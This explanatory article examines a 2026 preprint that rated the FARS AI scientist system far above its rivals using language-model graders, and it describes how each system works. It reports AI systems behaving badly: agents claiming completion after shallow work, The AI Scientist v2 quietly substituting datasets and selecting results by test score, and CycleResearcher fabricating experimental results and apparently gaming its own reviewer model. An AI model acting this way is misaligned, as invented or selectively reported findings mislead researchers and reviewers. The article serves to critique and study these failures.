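# The 2026 benchmark that rated FARS twice as good as other AI scientist systems

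## What did the preprint claim, and what is an AI scientist system?

An AI scientist system is software that takes a research topic, a problem or a dataset and produces a complete research paper with little or no human help. The preprint *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, August 2026) compared five such systems and reported that one, FARS, scored more than twice as high as any of the others. Of the three language models that did the grading, two gave FARS that lead and the third put it only slightly ahead.

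FARS (Fully Automated Research System) is a commercial product of Analemma, which first ran it in public in February 2026. Tang and 56 co-authors described it in *FARS* (2026), a paper that appeared on June 30. The benchmark compared it with two versions of The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, and with CycleResearcher and Data-to-Paper, which both came out of academic research. Ravideshik and Kejriwal took 15 research plans that FARS had generated earlier, ran the other four systems on them, and collected one paper per plan from each. Adding the 15 papers FARS had already written from the same plans brought the total to 75 papers. The language models GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded every paper on a scale from 1 to 5.

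Ravideshik and Kejriwal described FARS's scores as "more than 2× higher" and wrote of a "substantial quality gap". They did not write that FARS is twice as good, though readers could easily infer that from the first phrase. They also presented the work as the first quantitative benchmark for AI scientist systems, and as evidence that a panel of language models can grade these systems' papers reliably and at scale.

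Both list the start-up GRAIL as their affiliation. Kejriwal is its chief executive and also a research associate professor at the University of Southern California, according to New India Abroad's *Mayank Kejriwal*. In *The End of Academic Writer's Block?*, on the university's own news site, Gruet reported that Kejriwal and a doctoral student launched GRAIL in January 2026 as a tool that turns rough notes, spreadsheets and voice recordings into a paper ready for submission in under an hour. Kejriwal also told Gruet that he planned to have an "autonomous scientist" by that summer, an agent that would run computational experiments and write up the results. GRAIL therefore planned to enter the market it was measuring. However, none of the five systems compared is GRAIL's, and a company acting in its commercial interest would not be expected to publish a result that favours a likely competitor.

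### From a question to a paper

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains a typical question for such a system: how does the length of the "warmup" affect the training of a seven-billion-parameter language model? Warmup is the start of training, when the size of each adjustment to the model rises from almost zero to its full value. Engineers must choose how long warmup lasts, and a bad choice can waste computing time or make training unstable.

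A research agent would start by searching databases of papers for existing work on warmup. From that it forms a testable hypothesis, such as that longer warmup makes training steadier up to some point and only slows it after that. It then plans the experiment and writes training scripts that differ only in warmup length, so that any difference in the outcome is probably due to warmup. The agent runs the scripts, and if a run crashes, it changes the settings and tries again. Finally, it reads the logs, computes statistics, draws the plots and writes the full paper.

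Tie, Zhou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of AI Scientists*, divide the research process into six stages: literature review, idea generation, experimental preparation, experimental execution, scientific writing and paper generation. They find that the tools of 2022 and 2023 mostly automated one stage each, and they credit the first version of The AI Scientist, in 2024, with joining the stages into the first fully autonomous loop. But most of the more than 50 systems and related works in the survey were strong at two or three stages and immature in the rest.

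The systems also differ in where they start. Some receive only a broad field and must find their own question, while others begin from a dataset and look for patterns worth testing. In the preprint, most of the systems started from a proposal, a written plan with a hypothesis, some background and a set of planned experiments. One of the 15 proposals concerned the evaluation of web agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on websites. When a language model judges whether such an agent has succeeded, the agent's account of its reasoning can mislead the judge. The proposal was to test whether this could be caught cheaply by having the model judge each attempt twice, once with the reasoning and once with only the evidence of what the agent did. A system that receives this plan still has to build the judge, test it and report how it performed.

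Most AI scientist systems study machine learning for a practical reason. Lu, Lu and colleagues chose the field for The AI Scientist because its experiments typically take place entirely on a computer (*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, *Nature*, 2026). A program that can write and run code can therefore do the whole experiment itself, whereas a chemistry system needs robots to handle the liquids. Tie and colleagues describe a chemistry system, Coscientist, that had such robots. Experiments in code are also easier for other people to check. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, summarized a twelve-week study in which 936 agents wrote 936 studies, most of them on small language models. Anyone with the archive could test the results by running the code.

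### Why the papers are hard to grade

A research paper can't be graded against an answer key, because research is meant to find answers that aren't yet known. Some tests of research agents get around this by setting a number for the agent to improve, such as a model's accuracy on a given dataset. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) points out that such tests, including RE-Bench and MLE-Bench, leave out the choice of hypothesis. That choice is a large part of a scientist's work, and an AI scientist system is supposed to make it too. Tie and colleagues found no shared measure of quality across the field, only benchmarks that each cover a different ability.

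Peer review is the usual substitute for an answer key. A conference sends each submission to a few researchers in the same field, who comment on it and score it, and a senior reviewer or the organizers decide whether to accept it. In 2025, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist, with the organizers' consent, to a workshop, a smaller event attached to a major machine learning conference. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, where 6 meant "weak accept" and 7 meant "accept". Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual bar for acceptance, and the other two papers fell short. The bar was fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions while the main conference accepted 32 percent. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

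Peer review is also noisy, so a single decision is weak evidence of a paper's quality, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions independently. According to Lu and colleagues, the second committee rejected 52 percent of the papers the first had accepted and accepted 17 percent of those the first had rejected.

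There are also too few reviewers. Torres (2026), in *No. 027* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, relayed a count in which new mathematics papers on the main preprint server rose about 79 percent in the year to August 2026, while the supply of expert referees stayed the same. A system that can write papers around the clock makes that shortage worse.

People who have already worked on a question are better prepared to judge an AI system's research on it. *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese repost of a report from *Nature*'s publisher, describes a test of this kind by the Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who considers peer review an unreliable measure of AI research in particular. He had an AI system work on the questions behind two human-written papers, then asked the people who wrote them to grade the results. They had spent months on the same problems and knew where the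 difficulties lay, and they gave 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. But the test covered only two papers, and too few people know any one question that well to grade hundreds of papers this way.

Even an expert with plenty of time may miss a paper's worst faults, because they may not show in the text. Lu and colleagues report that common failures of The AI Scientist include code that does not implement the paper's main idea, errors in running the experiments, and inaccurate citations. A careful reader can look up a citation, but needs the paper's artifacts (its code, logs and raw results) to find out that the code does not do what the methods section describes. Such problems seem to be common. *RIDAR* (2026) reports that an automated detector found violations of research integrity in 99.7 percent of 300 runs by research agents. The detector makes mistakes, so the exact figure may be off, but the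 detector flagged more than 13 violations per run on average.

### Language models as reviewers

Because human review is slow and scarce, many developers of AI scientist systems use an LLM reviewer, a large language model (LLM) that reads a paper and scores it as a peer reviewer would. The model follows a set of instructions, often adapted from a conference's own guidelines, and returns scores with written comments. In the version built by Lu and colleagues, the model writes five separate reviews of each paper, then acts as the senior reviewer, weighing the five and making a decision. Google also used an LLM reviewer for its ScientistTwo system in September 2026. According to Torres, ScientistTwo's papers scored higher with AI reviewers than human-written papers that leading conferences had accepted.

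Ravideshik and Kejriwal had each of their three models grade every paper's originality, scientific rigor, clarity and significance, then combined the results into one consensus grade, called the synthesis score. This took 15 to 30 minutes a paper, fast enough for two people to compare five systems on 75 papers. The same comparison would be a serious undertaking with human experts.

An LLM reviewer usually sees only the finished paper. On the web-agent proposal, the reviewers praised the method in FARS's paper as "simple, intuitive, and clearly presented" and faulted the rival papers for leaving their methods undeveloped. Comments like these can be fair to the text even if the reported numbers are wrong. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had one automated reviewer read papers and ran a separate review with access to the artifacts. It concludes that the reviewer that read papers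 "cannot be trusted in isolation".

### Orderings and ratios

Ravideshik and Kejriwal used Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), to check whether their reviewers agreed. It measures how similarly two reviewers rank the same papers, from −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other to 1 when the rankings are identical. A value near 0 means the two rankings are almost unrelated.

Suppose two reviewers score five papers out of ten:

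| Paper | First reviewer's score (rank) | Second reviewer's score (rank) | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (1st) | 5 (2nd) | 1 |
| B | 8 (2nd) | 6 (1st) | 1 |
| C | 6 (3rd) | 4 (3rd) | 0 |
| D | 5 (4th) | 2 (5th) | 1 |
| E | 3 (5th) | 3 (4th) | 1 |

When no two papers tie, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank for each paper, Σd² is the sum of the squared differences and n is the number of papers. Here Σd² is 4 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The reviewers agree closely on the order, even though the second is much harsher, averaging 4.0 against the first reviewer's 6.2. Rank correlation doesn't measure that gap. It also doesn't show whether the shared order is correct, since two reviewers who miss the same flaws can agree closely.

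A scale with only five grades produces many ties. Tied papers share the average of the ranks they would have filled, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Suppose one reviewer gives five papers the grades 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and another gives them 2, 3, 1, 1, 1. They disagree about which paper is best and both give the other three the same grade, yet ρ is 0.875, higher than in the table. Agreement about which papers belong at the bottom is enough to produce a high ρ. Ravideshik and Kejriwal found a ρ of 0.907 between Gemini and Claude, which they took as validation of their method, but only about 0.32 between GPT-5.4 and either of the other two.

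Whether one score can be "twice" another depends on the kind of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, so coming fourth does not mean taking twice as long as the runner who came second. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, as length, weight and time do. In the preprint's running times, Data-to-Paper needed 20 minutes per paper and CycleResearcher 10, so Data-to-Paper took twice as long in any unit of time.

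Review grades are ordinal. A 4 is better than a 2, but the numbers are chosen labels, and the same five grades could run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5. The same two papers would then get a 3 and a 1, so one would have three times the other's score instead of twice. Conferences and researchers routinely average such grades, which already assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. A ratio between the averages also requires a zero point, where a paper has no quality at all, and a scale that starts at 1 doesn't establish where that point is.

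## How does FARS produce a paper?

FARS, the system with the highest scores in the preprint, comes from the Shanghai start-up Analemma. *Fudan MOSS team core members release a brand new multi-agent system* (2026), a news item from the day after the launch, names the developer as Shanghai Rixingji Intelligent Technology. *Rixingji* is Chinese for "analemma". Core members of the Fudan University team behind MOSS, a conversational language model, founded the company in March 2025. Tianxiang Sun is one of the six Analemma authors on the FARS paper, and Sun's home page lists the release of MOSS in February 2023 and a doctorate from Fudan in 2024.

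FARS is a multi-agent system that a company, Analemma, built and runs. It is commercial in that sense, but Tang and co-authors mention no price or customers. Ravideshik and Kejriwal's abstract calls FARS a "commercial autonomous AI scientist company", though the body of their preprint describes it as a multi-agent system. Analemma has put the papers from the first run on a public page, with their code and logs, but the FARS paper doesn't mention any release of the system's own code.

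### One hypothesis per paper

Tang and co-authors designed FARS to write papers that clearly state one hypothesis and attempt to test it. This is a smaller target than that of a typical conference paper, which proposes a method and supports it with many experiments. If the test refutes the hypothesis, FARS can still write the paper, as long as the experiment was a clear test and the paper openly states its limits.

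The news item on the launch suggests one reason for this choice. Researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished, so others unknowingly repeat them. The choice also suits a system that runs without supervision. If only positive results counted as finished, FARS would have to discard many completed projects or keep adjusting its experiments until one came out well. But a short paper contains little evidence, and human reviewers complained most about the experiments.

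FARS works through four stages in a fixed order: ideation, planning, experiment and writing. Each stage has its own agents, which are language models with instructions and tools for one part of the work. The agents pass on their results as files in a shared workspace, where the proposals, code, logs and drafts remain after the project ends. Later agents can look up what earlier ones did, and people can check a finished paper against those files. Because every stage has defined inputs and outputs, many projects can run at the same time.

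### From a topic to a proposal

Ravideshik and Kejriwal list a problem specification as FARS's input, as they do for three of the other four systems. But in the public run, FARS wrote the specifications itself. Analemma gave it nine broad topics, such as continual learning (teaching a model from a stream of new data without losing what it already knows), and allowed it to work outside them.

The six steps of ideation are literature review, a list of candidate directions, peer discussion, drafting, repeated revision and finalization. A lead agent searches open-access papers and public code. It builds a knowledge base containing the raw text of the papers, a summary of each one by a summarization agent, and a survey of the whole area. It uses this to find research gaps and possible ways to fill them. A peer discussion agent then argues against each candidate to eliminate weak ideas early. The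 lead agent turns a surviving idea into a proposal, and an evaluation agent accepts it, rejects it or sends it back with comments.

Language models are better at producing ideas that sound new than ideas that work in practice. Tang and co-authors cite research by Si and colleagues in which reviewers could find a model's ideas novel but less feasible, and the ideas fared worse still once people carried them out. FARS only considers directions it can test automatically, within a fixed computing budget and without people labelling data by hand. This rules out some unworkable ideas but also many good questions.

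The evaluation agent normally has to accept a proposal before FARS moves on. After repeated failures, though, FARS sends on the best draft so far, because the revisions could otherwise go on forever. Some of its papers may therefore come from proposals that the evaluation agent never accepted. Tang and co-authors don't report how many.

### A plan that software can check

A research project can take hours or days, far longer than the programming tasks that language-model agents usually do well. Tang and co-authors say that on such long tasks, agents try to do everything in one go, without enough thought for each part, and often declare the work finished after a shallow attempt.

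For this reason FARS doesn't simply give its experiment agent a goal. A planning agent reads the proposal, looks up how related studies set up their experiments, and writes a machine-readable plan. The plan consists of separate items, each with ordered steps and precise instructions, and every item belongs to one of five categories. For the question about warmup in the previous section, they might look like this:

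| Category | Purpose | Possible item in a warmup study |
|---|---|---|
| Environment configuration | Prepare the software and data | Install the training code and load the model |
| Baseline experiments | Establish what to compare against | Train with the usual warmup length |
| Main experiments | Test the hypothesis | Train with several longer warmups |
| Effectiveness evaluation | Decide whether to continue | Check whether longer warmup made training steadier |
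| Analysis experiments | Explain the result | Find out where the benefit stops |

Software then checks the plan's format, required fields, category names and order of steps. If the plan fails, the planning agent gets specific comments and rewrites it. These checks can't detect an unfair baseline.

### Running the experiments

An agent that both runs an experiment and reports on it can depart from the plan without anyone noticing. It may add experiments nobody requested, change the criteria for success, or declare success on incomplete results. FARS therefore uses a harness, ordinary software that controls the agents, to set the order of work. The harness assigns one item at a time and records progress, so the agent that starts the next item has the earlier results.

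For each item, the experiment agent looks through the available models and datasets and drafts a plan. An independent review agent compares the plan with the proposal and sends it back until the two match, and only then does the experiment agent run the code. Afterwards, the experiment agent assesses whether it completed the item, and the harness checks that all the expected output is there. The harness's check doesn't depend on a language model's opinion, but it only covers completeness, so the agents still have to judge whether the code correctly tested the hypothesis.

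After the main experiments, FARS runs an effectiveness evaluation to decide whether further analysis is worthwhile. If the evidence doesn't support the hypothesis, FARS skips that analysis to save computing time and keeps the negative result for the paper.

Other parts of this stage deal with more mundane failures. Machine learning software depends on many libraries whose versions have to match, and an agent that installs everything from scratch wastes most of its effort on installation. FARS therefore provides a base installation that the agent can't change and a separate space where it can add packages. Language models also tend to use outdated commands for a tool even when they can explain the ideas behind it, so the agent can look up verified code examples in a collection that covers 19 areas of research practice. The agent requests GPUs, the processors that train and run the models,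 through an interface that takes them back when the task ends. FARS saves the output of every task as soon as the task finishes, so a later crash doesn't destroy it.

### Writing from the evidence

FARS decides what a paper will claim before it writes any prose, because a language model writing up an experiment can easily include claims that the results don't support. An analysis agent reads the proposal, plan, results and related work, and decides which claims the paper can make. It then writes a blueprint that links each central claim to the experiments, files, figures and literature behind it. A writing agent drafts the paper section by section from this blueprint.

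FARS makes its plots by running scripts on the saved results, so a language model doesn't write out the data points. After drafting, it checks the citations, figures and tables, compares the numbers in the text with the source files, and looks for unsupported or overstated claims. Tang and co-authors claim only that this reduces invented results, and human reviewers with access to the artifacts still reported some.

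### One paper from hypothesis to manuscript

Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) released FARS's paper FA0328 as *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, with FARS as first author. The paper is about a weakness in language models, which are more likely to miss the answer to a question when it is in a document near the middle of a long text. An existing method called Attention Sorting measures how much attention each document gets, meaning how heavily it weighs in the model's calculation of the next word. It then moves the documents with the most attention to the end, where the model makes better use of them, and repeats. Five rounds can work much better than one, but they take much longer.

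FARS's hypothesis was that Attention Sorting needs several rounds mainly because a document's position distorts its attention score. A relevant document far from the end may get too little attention in the first round, and so be sorted into the wrong place. If the scores are corrected for position, one round should be enough.

To make the correction, FARS first adds up the attention each document *i* receives to get a raw score aᵢ. It then estimates b(p), the attention an irrelevant document at position p would typically get. Almost all the documents are irrelevant, so FARS can drop the few with the highest scores, group the rest by position and take the median or mean of each group. It then reorders the documents by a corrected score, either sᵢ = aᵢ − b(pᵢ) or sᵢ = aᵢ ÷ b(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the document's position.

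The test used artificial questions, each with one document that contained the answer among roughly 165 that didn't. FARS ran 600 questions on each of two older language models and recorded how often the model's reply contained the right answer:

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One round | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One round with the correction | 94.8% | 55.8% |
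| Five rounds | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The hypothesis failed. On the YaRN model, the correction closed only 37 percent of the gap between one round and five, since (55.83 − 47.17) ÷ (70.67 − 47.17) ≈ 0.37. It made no difference on the LLaMA model, but that is weak evidence because a single round without the correction already put the right document at position 165 of 166 on average, which left almost nothing to correct. The negative result therefore depends mostly on one model and one test.

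FARS also chose the settings for its correction using the same questions it used for the final scores, as the paper acknowledges. This usually makes a new method look better than it is. The method still fell short, so the flaw doesn't undermine the negative result. But the title claims more than the experiment showed, which was only that this particular correction was not enough. A better estimate of the effect of position might have closed more of the gap.

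According to a disclosure on FA0328's first page, FARS did the research and wrote the text. The human authors checked the paper, made minor edits, and confirmed that the references were real and that the results came from code that had actually run. FA0328 is a favourable example, because it is one of only three papers from the run that Analemma posted to a preprint server after this kind of check, and its reviewers rated it well above the average FARS paper.

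Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) posted another of the three as *Output-Space Allocation Costs for Calibration-Guided LLM Compression*. Engineers who compress a language model must decide how much to shrink each layer. An existing method, ROCKET, bases this decision on how much compression changes the numbers stored in a layer. FARS tried using the change in the layer's output instead. At 50 percent compression, one model's average accuracy on eight tests rose from 52.3 to 53.1 percent, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 16 percent. The abstract gives both results, but it presents the experiment as a test of one change. The new measure also led FARS to pick different settings for compressing the individual layers, so either change could have caused the small gain in accuracy.

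### A speed-up that came from a bad baseline

The engineer Lei Mao (2026), in *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, examined "Cap-and-Spill", a FARS paper whose main result was probably wrong. It is about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. The baseline method reserved space for the worst case of 43 tokens per expert, although most of that space usually stayed empty. FARS's method reserved space for 16 tokens and sent any overflow in a second pass, and the paper reported that this was faster.

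Mao couldn't see where the saving came from. To cover the worst case, the second pass would need space for the other 27 tokens, so the two passes together would still send 43. Mao then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review the released code, and Claude attributed the entire speed-up to three defects in FARS's version of the baseline. One was that the baseline stopped 17 times to synchronize the CPU and GPU, compared with 4 times for the new method. The second pass also had space for only 16 tokens instead of 27, so the new method silently lost some tokens.

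This is only one paper. Mao relied on a language model's reading of the code and did not report rerunning the experiment with a repaired baseline. But the objection about the 43 tokens holds regardless of what the language model found. FARS's checks can also miss this kind of error, because the reported speeds could match the logs and every claim could link to a real experiment even though the experiment compared a careful implementation with a careless one. Mao needed the code to find the problem, though the paper alone gave enough reason to suspect one.

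### The first public run

FARS started running on February 12, 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), an independent study of its output. FARS ran for 417 hours, a little over 17 days, while Analemma publicly streamed the system's work. It had a cluster of 160 NVIDIA GPUs and produced 166 complete papers.

The run used 21.6 billion tokens and cost about $186,000, according to Tang and co-authors, or about 130 million tokens and $1,120 per paper. A paper by the second version of The AI Scientist cost $26, according to the preprint. The $186,000 includes GPU fees and tokens, and probably leaves out salaries and the cost of developing the system. FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours on average, but a single paper could take much longer because it worked on many projects at once. If all 160 GPUs were available throughout, FARS had about 400 GPU-hours for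 each paper.

The nine starting topics all concerned AI. They included the automated evaluation of language models, memory in AI agents, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks where a program can check the answer. Of the papers, 72 stayed within these nine topics, and the other 94 were on topics that FARS had moved into by itself. The most common of these was AI safety and alignment, with 13 papers. Tang and co-authors count 67 narrower topics across all the papers.

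Analemma published every paper that FARS completed, including weak ones and negative results, so the collection is much less selective than a company's usual demonstration. But the papers are numbered up to at least FA0328, and there are only 166 of them. Tang and co-authors don't explain the missing numbers, which may belong to proposals that FARS rejected or projects that it never finished. If many projects failed before producing a manuscript, the published papers make FARS look more reliable than it is at turning ideas into manuscripts.

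### Which language models does FARS use?

Tang and co-authors don't name the language models behind FARS's agents. The only model they identify as part of the system is NanoBanana-Pro, a Google image model that draws the method diagrams. They also describe a service that lets the experiment agent use unnamed open and proprietary models from several providers in its experiments, for example to generate data or grade answers.

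FARS's lead in the preprint could come from its stages and checks, from stronger language models than its rivals had, or from the large amount of computing used for each paper. Tang and co-authors don't report running FARS with a different language model or without some of its checks, so readers can't tell from their paper how much each factor contributed.

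## Which four systems was FARS compared with?

Ravideshik and Kejriwal compared FARS with four older systems that do quite different jobs. One of them, CycleResearcher, doesn't run experiments and makes up the results in its papers.

| System | First paper | What goes in | Runs real experiments? | Language models in that paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-Paper | April 2024 | A dataset with a description | Yes, statistical analyses of the dataset | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
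| The AI Scientist v1 | August 2024 | A working program and one or two sample ideas | Yes, small ones | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder or Llama 3.1 |
| CycleResearcher | November 2024 | A list of references with their abstracts | No | Mistral and Qwen models, retrained |
| The AI Scientist v2 | April 2025 | A broad topic | Yes | Mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o |

### The AI Scientist v1

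The first version of The AI Scientist needs a template written by a person and can't start from a topic alone. A template is a small working program, such as one that trains a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. The system then looks for changes to the program that might be worth a paper.

It works in sequence, starting with a language model that proposes ideas, each with an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interest, feasibility and novelty. The system searches a database of papers and drops any idea that looks too similar to published work. A coding assistant called Aider then edits the template and runs up to five rounds of experiments, with up to four attempts to fix each failure. Aider keeps notes on the results and uses them to write the paper section by section. A built-in LLM reviewer then grades the paper, although the preprint lists v1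 as having no integrated review.

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines in detail one paper written by the system of the same name. The main numbers matched the experiment's logs exactly. But the generated paper named the wrong type of GPU (the system had no way of knowing which was used), and it described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement".

Lu and colleagues' main evidence of quality came from the system's built-in reviewer, which scored papers on the NeurIPS conference's scale, where accepted papers average about 6. In one set of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 ideas led to 38 finished papers, with an average score of 3.82 and a best score of 6. With Llama 3.1, the average was 2.30. They wrote that the system could produce papers above a top conference's acceptance threshold, but only its best papers did, and only according to their own reviewer.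 The papers cost about $10 to $15 each.

An independent test was less favourable. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, gave v1 a template for a simple movie recommender and asked for ways to reduce the recommender's energy use. Writing the template took 15 hours. The system rated all 12 ideas as novel, including well-known techniques and an idea that the testers had supplied. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors.

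The other seven produced papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. The papers had a median of five references, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Another experiment was meant to compare four settings of a method, but the system left the setting at 2 throughout, then reported that the method beat a baseline it had never rerun. Beel and colleagues compared the output to that of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline", though they found it remarkable that a paper required only about $6 and 3.5 hours of human work.

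They tested only one template and one small dataset, with GPT-4o as the language model, so the failure rates may not apply to other topics or newer models. But an AI scientist system that can't detect when its own experiment has gone wrong has a serious problem on any topic.

### The AI Scientist v2

The second version needs only a broad topic because it writes its own starting code. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) found that v1's experiments were often short-sighted because each one built directly on the last. They therefore arranged v2's experiments as a tree, so the system can try several directions at once and return to an earlier point when one fails.

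Each node of the tree is one attempt at an experiment, with a plan, a script, results and figures. If the script crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it runs, a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, inspects the figures. The system also marks the node as buggy if a legend is missing or a label is unclear. It then picks several nodes and creates a new attempt from each, to repair a buggy one or improve a working one. A language model chooses which working nodes to develop, based on their results and plots.

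This search has four stages. The system builds a working prototype, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. The best node from each stage becomes the starting point of the next. The system also repeats the best experiments with different random seeds so that the paper can report an average and a spread. One paper takes several hours to 15 hours.

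The best-known evidence for v2 is the workshop test described earlier, in which one of three submitted papers scored above the acceptance threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper after review, as it had agreed with the organizers beforehand, because the field had no rules yet for publishing research by AI. Lu and colleagues reported the test again in a March 2026 *Nature* paper covering both versions of the system.

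The team chose three of about 40 ideas that the system generated, ran each several times, and submitted the best resulting paper for each, unedited. Yamada and colleagues say that they wanted to find out whether v2 could produce at least one paper that passed review, and that they did not measure how often it would. Because of this selection, v2's typical paper could be much worse than the one that passed, and the preprint's runs had no such human selection.

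Even the successful paper had a flaw that readers could easily miss. It tested a method for helping neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the method didn't work. The team inspected the code and found that about 57 percent of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. They published two of the three workshop reviews, and neither mentions the overlap.

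One paper by v2 passed review at one workshop, and the team that built v2 judged that it didn't consistently reach even workshop level. Ravideshik and Kejriwal overstate this record when they write that "papers" by v2 were accepted at "workshops" and conclude that its output is competitive with professional researchers.

### Controlled tests of v2's research habits

If a system tries enough variants of an experiment and reports only the best, some of its apparent improvements will be luck. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested v2 and another system, Agent Laboratory, for this and three other pitfalls. They invented a task that the language models could not have seen in training, in which the system had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

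In one test, the researchers asked v2 to pick four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. Without information on how well earlier methods had done on each dataset, it chose evenly, and 18 percent of its picks came from the easiest group. That share rose to 47 percent when it had the information. Easy datasets make a new method look good, although v2 may simply have favored high numbers.

The researchers also tested whether the systems cheated by using the test data during training. They flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, so even a perfect method could score only about 80 or 70 percent without cheating. They found no sign that v2 had looked at the test data. But in five of 20 runs, it used only part of the supplied dataset or made up a new one, and in four of these it reported accuracies between 97 and 100 percent. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention the change in dataset.

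For the third pitfall, the researchers gave v2 two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the errors so that one would look better. v2 didn't pick the better-looking one, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used something else, such as a measure of its own.

The result on selective reporting was the worst. Researchers normally choose between methods using training and validation data, and use the test data only once at the end. Luo and colleagues gave v2 five candidate experiments and recorded which one it took forward. They then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but did so in 49 percent of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory showed the same bias, but less strongly.

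The researchers had to replace v2's discontinued coding model with o3-mini, so v2 might behave differently with another model. They also didn't test FARS. It tuned on the test questions in the Attention Sorting paper, which suggests it may have some of the same habits.

They then tested whether a language model could detect these pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had it, and added examples by hand where the systems had produced too few. With only the paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 51 percent correctly, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it classified 74 percent correctly. A newer model might do better, but no model can find a discarded experiment in a paper that never mentions it. An LLM reviewer that sees only v2's paper could even reward a suspiciously high score.

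### CycleResearcher

CycleResearcher comes from a team led from Westlake University in China. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could learn to write better papers from an automated reviewer's feedback. They trained two models, CycleResearcher to write papers and CycleReviewer to grade them.

CycleReviewer was trained on reviews of several thousand submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. CycleResearcher was trained on more than 12,000 published papers. It takes a list of references with their abstracts and writes the paper in steps, alternating between an outline and the full text. It starts with the motivation and main idea, then writes the introduction and method, and finally the experimental setup and results.

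Next, the two models worked together. For each reference list, CycleResearcher wrote three papers and CycleReviewer scored them. Training then made CycleResearcher more likely to write papers like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write papers like the lowest. For a reference list x and a paper y, the method starts from

s(x, y) = (β ÷ |y|) × log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y when given x, |y| is the length of the paper, and β is a constant. If y₁ is the best paper and y₂ the worst, training reduces the loss

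−log σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂) − γ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ is the margin by which the better paper should win. The loss shrinks as the model comes to favour y₁ over y₂. A second term, which keeps the model likely to write y₁ at all, turned out to be essential: without it, the text became repetitive and full of errors.

No step in this process checks whether an experiment happened. To speed up training, Weng and colleagues required the model to make up its experimental results, and they state in a footnote that the results in their study "are fabricated and do not represent real experimental data". Their wider design leaves experiments to separate code-writing models, but they considered running experiments outside the scope of their work. Yamada and colleagues also describe CycleResearcher as going from idea to manuscript without running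 experiments.

The preprint doesn't mention this. It describes CycleResearcher as carrying out "the full spectrum of research activities", and it describes no extra step for running experiments in the setup. So the results in CycleResearcher's 15 papers are probably invented too.

Because CycleResearcher invents its results, it can write a paper around any numbers, which could give it an advantage with a reviewer who sees only the text. If so, the scores would understate FARS's lead over it. But outscoring CycleResearcher is weak evidence that FARS is good at research, because CycleResearcher only plans and writes.

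The preprint also misstates the scale of CycleResearcher's own score. It reports an average of 5.36 "on a standardized 5-point scale", but the scale actually runs from 1 to 10, where 5 is borderline for rejection and 6 is close to acceptance. On the same scale, human-written preprints averaged 5.24, accepted conference papers averaged 5.69, and ten papers by The AI Scientist v1 averaged 4.31.

All these scores came from CycleReviewer, the model whose scores CycleResearcher was trained to raise. Human reviewers gave lower scores. Three specialists in language technology read papers by both systems under ICLR's guidelines and gave CycleResearcher an average of 4.8 and v1 an average of 3.6. Submissions to ICLR 2024 averaged about 5.5. The CycleResearcher papers came from a procedure that generates 100 papers and keeps the best. CycleReviewer gave papers chosen this way an average of about 7.0,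 more than two points above the human score. One would expect this gap if CycleResearcher had partly learned what raises CycleReviewer's scores instead of how to write a better paper.

The specialists, who saw only the main text, also rated CycleResearcher's papers higher for soundness, at 2.6 out of 4 against 2.2 for v1's. Yet v1 had run its experiments, while CycleResearcher had invented its own. Careful selection may explain part of the difference, but the result shows that invented experiments can look as sound as real ones, even to experienced reviewers.

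### Data-to-Paper

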